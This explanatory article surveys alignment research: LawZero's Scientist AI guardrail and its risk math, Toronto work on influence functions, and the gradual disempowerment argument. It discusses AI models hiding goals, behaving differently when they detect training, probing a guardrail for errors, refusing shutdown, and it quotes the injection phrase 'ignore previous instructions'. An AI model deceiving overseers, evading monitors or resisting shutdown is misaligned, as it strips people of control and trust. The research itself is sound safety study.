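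The world model does not pick one theory and discard the rest. It gives each a probability using Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". So a theory is more probable if it predicts the data well and was plausible to begin with. The starting probability, P(theory), is called the prior, and the updated one is called the posterior.

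The prior favours short theories. In the simplest version, each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable. It becomes equally probable only if it gives the observed data 1,024 times as much probability as the shorter theory does.

To answer a question, the inference machine averages over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = sum over all theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

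This average gives more weight to more probable theories. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, and the chance of rain tomorrow is 90% under one and 10% under the other, the system should report 50%.

### Checking an agent's action

LawZero wants to use such estimates as a guardrail for AI agents. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that treats Scientist AI as one safeguard among several, gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the guardrail has three theories about the patch, with these invented numbers:

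| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to the average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The patch works as intended | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| The patch conflicts with an older program | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0050 |
| An attacker has altered the patch | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |
| Average | | | 0.0357 |

If the owner has set a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that used only the most likely theory would put the risk at 0.1% and allow the patch. The least likely theory accounts for 84% of the estimated risk, so the guardrail can stop the agent even when an attack is not probable.

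Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If an agent took 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of it causing harm at least once would be 63%. An owner would therefore need a much lower limit for an agent that acts thousands of times a day, or a total risk budget that the agent gradually uses up.

### A more cautious rule

The average can be far too low if an unlikely theory is true. If an attacker has altered the patch, the chance of harm is 60%, not 3.57%. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for a rule whose estimate would almost never be lower than the true risk.

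They compare the problem to a committee in which one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. In a vote, the majority could overrule that member. Following the most worried member would be safe, but a large committee will nearly always have someone who objects. Their solution is to follow the most worried member whose theory is reasonably plausible:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
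2. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Take the highest chance of harm under any theory that remains.
4. Block the action if that figure is above the limit.

For the patch, the fractions in the second step are 0.70/0.70 = 1, 0.25/0.95 ≈ 0.26 and 0.05/1.00 = 0.05. The choice of α then decides the result:

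| α | Theories kept | Estimated chance of harm | With a 1% limit |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 0.05 | All three | 0.6 | Block |
| 0.1 | First two | 0.02 | Block |
| 0.5 | First only | 0.001 | Allow |

When α is 0.1, the estimate of 2% is lower than the ordinary average of 3.57%. The rule is reliably more cautious than the average only when α is small.

How small α must be depends on the prior. Let δ be the chance of failure that the owner will accept. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate will never fall below the true risk. This works because the true theory generates the data, so the chance that its posterior probability ever drops below δ times its prior probability is at most δ.

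The guarantee can require a very cautious guardrail. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million and the owner wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below one in 20 million. The guardrail would then have to take extremely improbable theories into account, and would probably block many harmless actions.

The proof also assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and that the system can calculate the posterior exactly. It allows pieces of data to depend on each other, whereas a simpler rule in the same paper requires them to be independent. The simpler rule chooses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and chance of harm. Here that would be the attacker theory, so the estimate would be 60%. This rule is guaranteed to work only after enough data has arrived, and its proof does not give the amount.

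This work belongs to a wider programme that Bengio, David Dalrymple and others described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in 2024. They proposed that a safe system should have a world model, a specification of what counts as unacceptable, and a verifier that checks actions against both. The cautious rule is a possible verifier, but it doesn't settle how to write the specification.

### The exploding slot machine

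In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues tested their rules in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose one of ten arms on a slot machine. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see, and a hidden list determined which features earned a reward. There were 1,024 possible lists, and each served as a theory. The reward also varied randomly, so the agent had to learn from experience which list was correct.

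If a payout went above a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended. The researchers set the threshold at about the average payout of the best arm, so the most profitable choice was also the most dangerous. This setup imitates a company whose profits conflict with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games.

They compared the two cautious rules with the ordinary average and with a "cheating" guardrail that knew the correct list. With a strict limit, the average prevented all explosions and the cheating guardrail prevented nearly all. When the limit allowed a 10% risk per turn, explosions were common even under the cheating guardrail, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

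Under the main cautious rule, setting α near zero blocked almost every action, which led to few explosions but also little reward. Setting α near one blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. Medium values gave results similar to the ordinary average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In a separate check, high values of α usually led to underestimates of the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

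The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule in practice. All 1,024 lists began with equal probability, so a 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005, and at that level the guardrail would probably block nearly everything. There were also few enough theories for the researchers to calculate the probability of each one exactly, which a system reasoning about the real world could not do.

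There are few other experiments on Scientist AI. LawZero's main safety paper, from 2026, contains none, and LawZero does not appear to have published a test of a complete system.

### How neural networks would approximate the average

A theory made of just 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ possible versions, far too many to add up. Bengio and his co-authors propose training a neural network to estimate the result. The training is slow, but the network can then answer each new question quickly. Researchers call this amortised inference because the work of training is spread over many later answers.

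One tool for this is the GFlowNet (generative flow network), which Bengio and others at Mila introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to its score. If the objects are theories and the score is P(data | theory) × P(theory), it produces theories in proportion to their posterior probability, without having to sum the scores of all theories.

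The network's task is like directing water through branching pipes. Suppose the three theories about the patch have scores of 70, 25 and 5. The first junction separates the two theories without an attacker from the one with an attacker, so 95 units of water should go one way and 5 the other. The next junction should split the 95 units into 70 and 25. During training, the network adjusts these flows until the amount entering each junction matches the amount leaving it and each endpoint receives its score. It then chooses a branch at random, with probability proportional to the flow.

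An ordinary system trained to maximise a score would learn to produce the first theory every time. A GFlowNet should still produce the attacker theory about 5% of the time, and the guardrail needs that theory to detect the danger.

Tristan Deleu, Bengio and others used GFlowNets in 2022 to infer which variables cause which. Edward Hu and colleagues later adapted the approach to language models, using it to generate chains of reasoning. Hu's co-authors included Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie, one of Bengio's critics at Mila. Both papers are evidence that parts of the plan work on limited problems, but neither produced a general model of the world.

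*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the design that does not depend on GFlowNets. A Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, either directly or with help from an Explainer. The Explainer generates other statements that may be relevant, the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true, and the system averages the results over several sets of these statements.

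For example, the Predictor may give an uncertain estimate of whether a mathematical conjecture is true. The Explainer could generate a proof sketch, and the Predictor could then estimate how likely each step is to hold. A good sketch would raise the probability the Predictor assigns to the conjecture and give people an explanation to inspect.

### Why the data must separate facts from claims

Companies train language models to continue text that people wrote. That text includes lies, flattery and descriptions of people trying to save their own lives, and a model can learn to imitate all of this behaviour. LawZero wants Scientist AI to explain why people write such text without imitating it.

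The 2026 design therefore labels everything in the training data as either a fact or something that somebody said. Only direct measurements, the results of calculations and proven statements count as facts. Everything else is recorded with its source and date. If the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the training data would record that the society made the statement and leave open whether it was true.

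When the Explainer considers why someone made a claim, it must include the possibility that the claim is true. Suppose a company announces that its new drug is safe. The drug may be safe, the company may want to sell it, or both. Medical records and the company's past announcements could help the system judge how likely each explanation is. The system's owner could then ask whether the drug is safe and, separately, what the company would say about it, and get different answers. A model that only imitates text could easily confuse the two questions.

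The same separation should make prompt injection harder. In this common attack, someone hides a command such as "ignore previous instructions" in a web page that an AI system reads. Scientist AI would treat the command as a record of what the page contains. An attacker could still try to corrupt the labelling process, and Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have solved that problem.

The authors have also not built the labelling process, and their paper gives requirements for it but no complete method. Labelling mistakes could be serious because the system treats recorded facts as certain but can doubt claims. A faulty sensor reading labelled as a fact would therefore do more damage than the same number labelled as a newspaper's claim. The authors recommend quality checks and more cautious answers where the data may be wrong.

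Most writing outside science and mathematics consists of claims, so the system would see few confirmed facts about politics or personal relationships. LawZero expects it to apply what it learns about truth in one subject to others. This is plausible because one fact can explain many people's statements. However, LawZero lists it as an assumption that experiments still have to test.

### Why LawZero expects no hidden goals

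A chatbot that learns from users' ratings can raise its score by flattering or manipulating people. LawZero's central rule is that training must never reward Scientist AI for what its answers cause. It learns from a fixed set of data, and nobody may choose between two versions of it by comparing what happened after people used them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls this property "consequence invariance".

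The system may still predict consequences, including those of its own answers. What happens after an answer can also enter the data for a later version, but only as an ordinary record.

The safety argument has three parts. First, the harms in question would require the Predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. Second, few of the possible neural networks make exactly that combination of errors. Third, training does not push the Predictor towards those few. Bengio and colleagues express the result as

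P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly created networks with about the same training error. *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most 0.1%. If *C* were also a million, the formula would only show that the risk is at most 100%.

The paper illustrates why *R* should be small with a guardrail for a mental health chatbot. For the chatbot to harm 100 healthy users gradually, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 important messages for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, which is a decimal point followed by 19,999 zeros and a one.

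The authors point out that the theorem does not assume independence, and errors in a real network are unlikely to be independent. A network that failed to recognise slow emotional manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one network in 1,000 had this weakness, *R* would be at least about one in 1,000. The theorem would still be correct, but it would be much less reassuring.

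The authors acknowledge that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Estimating *R* by sampling is also hard, because a randomly created network almost never performs as well as a trained one. The authors suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would disprove the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. A search that found none would be encouraging, but it might have missed some.

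They also offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt the third part. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the correct posterior, which has no goals, so it would be safe if the guardrail worked well with perfectly honest estimates. This argument does not show how safe the Predictor would be before it got close to that posterior.

### From guardrail to safe agents

The guardrail is due to come first, and the companies that build agents would not have to redesign them to use it.

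A more capable version could help scientists by suggesting theories and then finding an experiment to distinguish between them. If two theories about a disease were equally likely, for example, an experiment with a 90% chance of a positive result under one and 10% under the other would be more useful than one with a 50% chance under both. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system could design such experiments without pursuing goals of its own. People or laboratory robots would then carry them out.

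In its longest-term use, Scientist AI would help researchers work out how to build superintelligent systems safely. These might include agents that use a Predictor to estimate consequences and separate code to choose actions. People could read that code to see what the agent was trying to do. The 2026 safety argument covers only the Predictor, so these agents would need their own.

### Could a predictor still acquire goals?

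Training might produce a network that has an aim of its own and predicts accurately only because accuracy serves that aim. It could give accurate answers for months, then underestimate a critical risk when doing so would further its aim.

Bengio and colleagues reply that training does not reward such an aim, and that false estimates of harm would count as errors. The Explainer must also explain its reasoning in ordinary language, so people could notice signs of a plan. The Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which should make a long deception harder. But copies of the same network could follow the same hidden rule without memory.

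LawZero accepts that a network may also contain knowledge that never appears in its explanations. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge", and LawZero has only a partial solution. The training penalty also works only if the network makes its false estimates during training. A network that could recognise when it was being trained might give accurate estimates then and deceptive ones later.

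An experiment that LawZero lists among its research bears on this possibility. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi, Spencer Kitts and colleagues tested ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. While a model read one sentence, the researchers either switched off some of its internal signals or added random noise to them. They then asked it multiple-choice questions, such as which sentence it had been reading when they interfered.

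All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. One model, Qwen3-32B, could do this to some extent without examples, and it improved as the disturbance became stronger.

Dropout, a common training technique, switches off signals at random, so a model that notices it might have a clue that it is being trained. The experiment weakens the assumption that a network cannot tell training from use, though it did not involve Scientist AI or show that any model used the clue to deceive anyone.

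### What if a prediction changes the outcome?

A system that only answers questions can still influence events. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) gives the example of an AI that is sealed off from the world but persuades its supervisors to release it. The paper proposes two safer designs. One answers as if nobody would read the answer, and the other can only choose from a short list of answers that people already consider safe.

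A forecast can cause problems by changing the outcome it predicts, even without persuasion. Suppose depositors stay calm if a trusted system forecasts a 5% chance that their bank will collapse, but rush to withdraw their money if it forecasts 90%. The chance of collapse would then be 5% after the first forecast and 90% after the second. Either forecast would be accurate, and the system's choice between them could decide whether the bank survives.

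In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking Scientist AI what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or had no influence. This removes its opportunity to steer events, but the forecast may be wrong in the real world, where people will read it.

The 2026 design instead treats publishing a forecast as an action with consequences. A forecast *q* is consistent if the Predictor would still give *q* after taking its publication into account. If several forecasts are consistent, separate code chooses one by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. In the bank example, the code would choose to publish 5%. Most people would agree with that choice, but it goes beyond prediction because somebody had to decide that saving the bank was better.

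*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the system keep the whole range of consistent answers. A guardrail could then compare the highest probability of harm in the range with its limit, and release the answer, withhold it or defer the decision. This is more cautious than using a single number, though a wide range could make the guardrail withhold many useful answers.

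Consequence invariance also has gaps. In an example from the 2026 paper, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and forecasts influence the direction. The condition prevents the Predictor from pulling the number towards, say, plus 5 from both sides, because it must treat plus 5 and minus 5 alike. But the condition allows it to pull the number towards zero, which is the same distance from both. The condition therefore rules out only some kinds of steering, and how many depends on how symmetrical the real situation is.

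### Who decides what counts as harm?

The guardrail can only estimate the chance of harm once someone has defined harm. A narrow definition will miss some harms, and a broad one could make the guardrail block almost everything. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition to people. They concede that a definition no powerful system could exploit would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

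They reply that the definition does not have to be perfect. Someone could write it in ordinary language, and the Predictor would account for several interpretations. For instance, if there were a 20% chance that "serious damage" included a day-long power cut, the guardrail would give that interpretation some weight. This should help with ambiguous words, but it does not help if that person forgot to mention a whole category of harm.

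The records of past harm can also be misleading. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm happens with a theory about when somebody records it. If the records have always been correct, both theories fit the data equally well. An agent could then hide harm by tampering with the records. The cautious rule keeps both theories if α is small enough, so a guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering, provided the definition of harm includes it.

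The guardrail would also need a safe alternative action for cases where doing nothing is dangerous. The 2026 argument assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which is reasonable for a software patch that can wait until tomorrow. But if an agent is adjusting a patient's ventilator, doing nothing could be fatal.

### Do the guarantees survive approximation?

The theorems about the cautious rule assume that the system can calculate the posterior, whereas a neural network would only estimate it. In the patch example, if the network's estimate left out the attacker theory, the probabilities of the other two would rise to about 0.74 and 0.26, and the average chance of harm would fall from 3.57% to 0.6%. The guardrail would then allow the patch.

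Such a mistake could easily happen. If the system drew 20 theories at random from the correct posterior, it would miss the attacker theory 36% of the time. With 100 draws, that would fall to 0.6%. But the most dangerous possibilities could be much less likely than 5%, and finding them would require many more draws or a deliberate search for alarming theories.

Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power should make Scientist AI both safer and more accurate, because training has a single best solution. They also recommend wider safety margins and withholding an answer when the system is uncertain. But more computing power cannot supply missing evidence. If nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is dangerous, even a perfect posterior may underestimate the risk.

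An agent could also search for the guardrail's mistakes. The 2026 accuracy argument shows that, under its assumptions, overconfident answers to the questions people normally ask become rare. But an agent that proposed thousands of slightly different actions might still find one whose risk the guardrail underestimated. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem, and the 2026 paper's guarantee does not cover deliberate attacks.

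Even a correct estimate can do harm if an agent misunderstands it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studied guardrails that forecast the risk of an action and report it to the agent. In one case, an agent was handling an appeal to restore a video, and the guardrail gave its proposed action a risk score of zero. The agent took this as confirmation that it had met all the procedural conditions and went ahead with the action.

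Scientist AI would be able to block an agent's actions, so the agent could not ignore a warning. But agents and people could still mistake the absence of a block for proof that an action was safe. *AI Safety* therefore recommends combining Scientist AI with independent checks and operational controls.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio recognised in 2023 that a program could use a predictor's answers to pursue a goal, and the 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not rule this out. Such a program could list 1,000 possible plans, ask which was most likely to make its owner rich, carry out that plan's first step and ask again.

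The design would put the goal in ordinary code, where an inspector could find it more easily than in the settings of a neural network. This would help an honest company or a regulator, but it would not stop a malicious owner, who could also remove the guardrail or raise its limit.

Bengio's answer to misuse is mostly political. In an interview with Fortune, he said that even a safe method could be misused and that strong governance was also necessary, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). Scientist AI might therefore reduce the risk of losing control by accident without much changing the risk of deliberate misuse. A very accurate predictor could even increase the risk of misuse by making its owner's plans more effective.

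### Would it come too late or cost too much?

Bengio has said a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it checks. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he described a plan to demonstrate the method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading commercial systems.

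The 2026 paper makes this plan harder because its Predictor does not start from an existing language model. LawZero would have to train it from scratch on newly labelled data. According to the paper, experiments with existing models could still show whether the approach improves safety and reasoning. Positive results would be useful evidence, but the main safety argument would not apply to those models.

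Running the guardrail could also be expensive. If each check needed 100 draws, checking an agent's 1,000 actions would require 100,000 draws. The agent's owner could save money by checking only actions with serious consequences, but would need a reliable way to recognise those actions in advance.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises the guardrail plan more directly. It gives mathematical reasons why a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful system. Roughly, a user could disguise a request as a puzzle that the agent has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not. A filter as capable as the agent would avoid this, but the paper argues that there would then be little reason to use the untrusted agent, since the trusted system would have similar abilities and probably cost about the same.

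LawZero partly answers the first point. Scientist AI would check the actions an agent proposes as well as the requests it receives, and an action may reveal what a disguised request hid. But the agent might disguise its actions too, so the guardrail would still need abilities comparable to the agent's.

The second point is a good argument for using Scientist AI alone when people only need an answer. But people also want AI systems to carry out tasks, and checking a plan may be much easier than finding one. Bengio and colleagues presented the guardrail partly as a precaution in case society built powerful agents despite the danger, which companies are already doing.

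Bengio told Fortune that he was increasingly confident that he would succeed within a reasonable time, but acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still choosing agents for the prospect of quick profits and lower costs. A guardrail is easier to sell to those companies than a system meant to replace agents, because it would let them keep the agents they have.

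## What alignment research is done in Toronto?

Three computer scientists at the University of Toronto do most of the city's alignment research. Roger Grosse traces a model's answers back to the text it learned from, and Sheila McIlraith designs agents that do their jobs without causing trouble for others. David Duvenaud studies the risk that people slowly lose influence because AI does their work and makes their decisions, which could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner. The three have no joint plan comparable to LawZero's.

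### Which training examples made a model say something?

When a chatbot asks its user not to switch it off, it may be repeating science fiction from its training data, or it may have worked out that it can achieve nothing once it is off. The second explanation is more worrying, but the reply could look the same in both cases. Researchers use training data attribution to try to tell the two apart by finding the training examples that contributed most to the reply.

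The obvious method is to remove one example, train the model again and compare the two versions. For a large language model this would take a full training run per example, so nobody can do it. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and the formula is

influence = −(query gradient) × (curvature matrix)⁻¹ × (training example's gradient).

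The query gradient measures how fast the quantity the researcher wants to explain, such as the log-probability of the reply, changes with each of the model's parameters (its numerical settings). The training example's gradient measures how fast the model's error on that example changes with each parameter. The curvature matrix measures how sharply the slope of the total training error changes as the parameters change. Where the curvature is high, a single example cannot change the parameters much.

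Suppose a model has only one parameter, with a query gradient of 2, a curvature of 4 and a training gradient of −1. Then

influence = −2 × 1/4 × (−1) = 0.5.

A training gradient of −1 means that raising the parameter reduces the error on the example, so training on it raises the parameter. The curvature of 4 limits the increase to a quarter of a unit. Each unit of increase in the parameter adds 2 to the query score, so the score rises by 0.5. This is the effect per unit of extra weight on the example. One more copy in a training set of 1,000 examples has a weight of 1/1,000, so it would raise the score by about 0.0005.

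The curvature matrix is the hard part in practice because it has a row and a column for every parameter, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated the matrix with EK-FAC, which extends a method that Grosse and James Martens published in 2015. EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and builds the layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about a million each.

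This allowed the researchers to study models of up to 52 billion parameters, more than 170 times larger than any model others had studied with influence functions. In one test, they looked for the training texts that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down because it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, these texts merely shared phrases with the reply. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, and another said that an Israeli government had no right to "continue existing".

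For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and wants its crew to stay. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Neither shares much wording with the reply, but both are about wanting to go on living.

Grosse and colleagues saw the same shift from shared words to shared ideas in programming, mathematics and translation between languages. They also found that typical answers drew on many texts rather than a memorised few. They concluded that role-playing, including the reply about shutdown, came from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. That conclusion was somewhat reassuring in 2023, but it is weak evidence about today's much more capable models. Imitation can also be dangerous if the model is an agent that can act as Hal would.

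The researchers were surprised to find that a training text had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query. For example, a sentence beginning "The first president of the United States was" would help a model complete the same sentence later, but one beginning with George Washington's name would hardly help. The models' knowledge was therefore less flexible than their fluent answers suggested.

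The researchers could search only part of the training text, so they probably missed some influential passages. They also analysed models before fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a language model into an assistant and strongly affects how it behaves. Their formula describes small changes near the end of training, so it can miss an early example that changed how the model learned everything after it.

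### Do influence functions work?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) at Singapore Management University were more pessimistic. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, they found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the curvature step and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Better calculations can fix the approximation errors but cannot address the team's more basic objection that a change in a model's parameters does not always produce a matching change in its behaviour.

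Grosse's group worked on these calculations in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), which Andrew Wang wrote with Grosse, McIlraith and others. Their algorithm starts from the EK-FAC estimate and corrects it repeatedly. In the one-parameter example, if EK-FAC had put the curvature at 5 instead of 4, the first estimate of the influence would be 0.4. One correction would raise it to 0.48 and the next to 0.496, close to the correct 0.5. The researchers found that more accurate calculations of this kind could significantly improve attribution.

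A second paper from 2025, *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Bruno Mlodozeniec, Grosse, David Krueger of Mila and others, addresses randomness in training. Training twice on the same data gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. For example, a model might score 50 on a test of harmful behaviour in every training run. After developers add one document to the training data, it might score 0 in half of the runs and 100 in the other half. The average is still 50, so a method that measures only averages would classify the document as harmless.

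The paper also shows that influence functions follow from this approach without the older assumption that the training error is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. This helps explain why they work on neural networks at all. Neither paper fully answers the Singapore group's last objection, so an influence score is best treated as a lead to check, for example by training a small model with and without the suspect text.

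### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Data attribution is useful when a model behaves in a way its developers did not intend, but Duvenaud also worries about the effects of models that behave as intended. He told 80,000 Hours that even if developers could align AI with particular people or groups, civilisation as a whole might still move towards outcomes nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake.

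The full argument is in a paper by six authors, including Duvenaud and Krueger. The two lead authors work at Charles University in Prague and a group called Telic Research, so Toronto can claim only part of the credit. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the word "alignment" for institutions as well as for AI systems. An economy or a government is aligned, in their sense, if it broadly gives people what they want. They argue as follows:

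1. Economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. As AI takes over human work and judgement, the institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
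4. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. A company that grows rich through automation, for example, can spend the money on lobbying for weaker rules.
6. People eventually lose the power to command resources or influence events, possibly for good, although no AI system ever seized control.

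The second step matters most because it implies that rights and public services depend less on goodwill than people think. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend the vote. They add that South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or let them vote.

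The economic part of the argument starts with the United States, where wages and other payments for work have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI made the economy ten times larger while labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, workers would earn as much in total as before, and the growth figures would look excellent. But workers' share of all spending power would be a tenth of what it was, so businesses would have much less reason to make what workers wanted.

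The paper calls this "relative disempowerment". The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing could then become unaffordable even while entertainment is almost free.

This outcome could happen without any company wanting it. A firm that insisted on human review of every decision could lose customers to a faster rival that didn't. Students might stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer qualified people and a stronger reason to use AI.

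Culture is harder to measure. The paper notes that harmful ideas have always needed human followers, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an idea going without human followers. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their articles entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out a similar character in models from other companies.

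The Sydney case did little harm, but it is one of the few parts of the argument that researchers could test directly. With access to a later model's training data, they could use influence functions to check whether the articles contributed to its Sydney-like replies.

### Objections and replies

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may affect workers differently from earlier machines, which have replaced workers for more than two centuries and left most people richer. Those machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, which freed people to do more complicated work, but AI may be able to do that work too. In their simple model, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages today are not evidence against the theory, so it is difficult to test until late in the process.

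Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects a different outcome. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, he said that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He thinks jobs will change radically, but that AI will greatly amplify what people can do. He was not replying to the paper, and the paper doesn't predict a sudden change either. The disagreement is over whether people will still add something once AI has become very capable. The best evidence would come from following people who lost work in occupations that AI has already transformed, such as programming, to find out what they did next.

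*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption. The criticism is fair, because mass unemployment could cause unrest, or a government could restrict AI, long before machines had replaced most people. But an interruption would have to last, because the argument would apply again if companies resumed after five years with the same incentives.

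People might also notice what was happening and vote to stop it. The paper responds that the companies that replaced workers would gain money and influence over public opinion, which they could use to resist new rules. That would make the process hard to stop but not impossible, since voters have restrained powerful industries before. However, voters would have the most power at the beginning, when the harm was hardest to see.

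More optimistically, people could live on shares or government payments instead of wages. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Duvenaud discussed how property rights could erode. Owners depend on courts and police to protect their rights, and a state that no longer needed its citizens might not enforce them. Countries with large oil revenues are a rough comparison. Norway shares wealth that does not come from most people's work, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to run the country.

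Aligned AI could also help people defend themselves. If everyone had an honest and capable AI adviser, it could warn them that they were giving up too much control. But if people who leave every decision to AI earn more than people who stop to check, each adviser might correctly tell its owner to delegate more, even though all the owners would be better off if nobody did. AI advisers might help people negotiate a way out of this trap, which would weaken the paper's argument.

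Kulveit and colleagues give no probability or timetable for their scenario. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it, and they call for research on how to measure disempowerment and protect human influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), by other researchers, turns the idea into a flowchart in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford what they need to survive. The flowchart makes the steps easier to examine individually, but it is not independent evidence that they will happen.

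### The post-AGI workshops

Duvenaud has helped organise three workshops on what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first was on 14 July 2025, during a machine learning conference in Vancouver, with support from the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Schaeffer's *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, a participant's notes, lists the other organisers as Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, all co-authors of the paper. The speakers did more than repeat the paper's argument.

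Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, then used game theory to argue the opposite for a world with only two states. He said such a world has an equilibrium, in which neither state gains by changing course alone, that maintains people's welfare. The two claims are compatible if rivalry among many states is harder to stabilise than rivalry between two. They also give researchers specific questions to work on, which the paper's broad argument does not always do.

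Another speaker, Jacob Steinhardt, proposed filling the internet with high-quality examples of AI systems acting on good values, so that future models would learn from them. This fits Grosse's finding that models that generate text about resisting shutdown are imitating similar texts. The proposal would be less useful if a model resisted shutdown because of its own reasoning that staying on would help it reach its goal.

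In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that he had still not heard an especially plausible account of how human interests would survive. He thought the best plan was basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He wished the organisers had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, and he worried that a calm academic meeting would give the impression that experts had the problem under control.

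The second workshop met in San Diego in December 2025. According to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, its organisers assumed that people would be able to control or align advanced AI, and asked what should happen next. One subject was how to share economic power in a politically stable way. A worldwide basic income is an obvious candidate, but even US$10 a day for eight billion people would cost about US$29 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of current world output. AI might make the world rich enough to afford that, but somebody would still have to persuade the countries and companies that owned the AI to pay.

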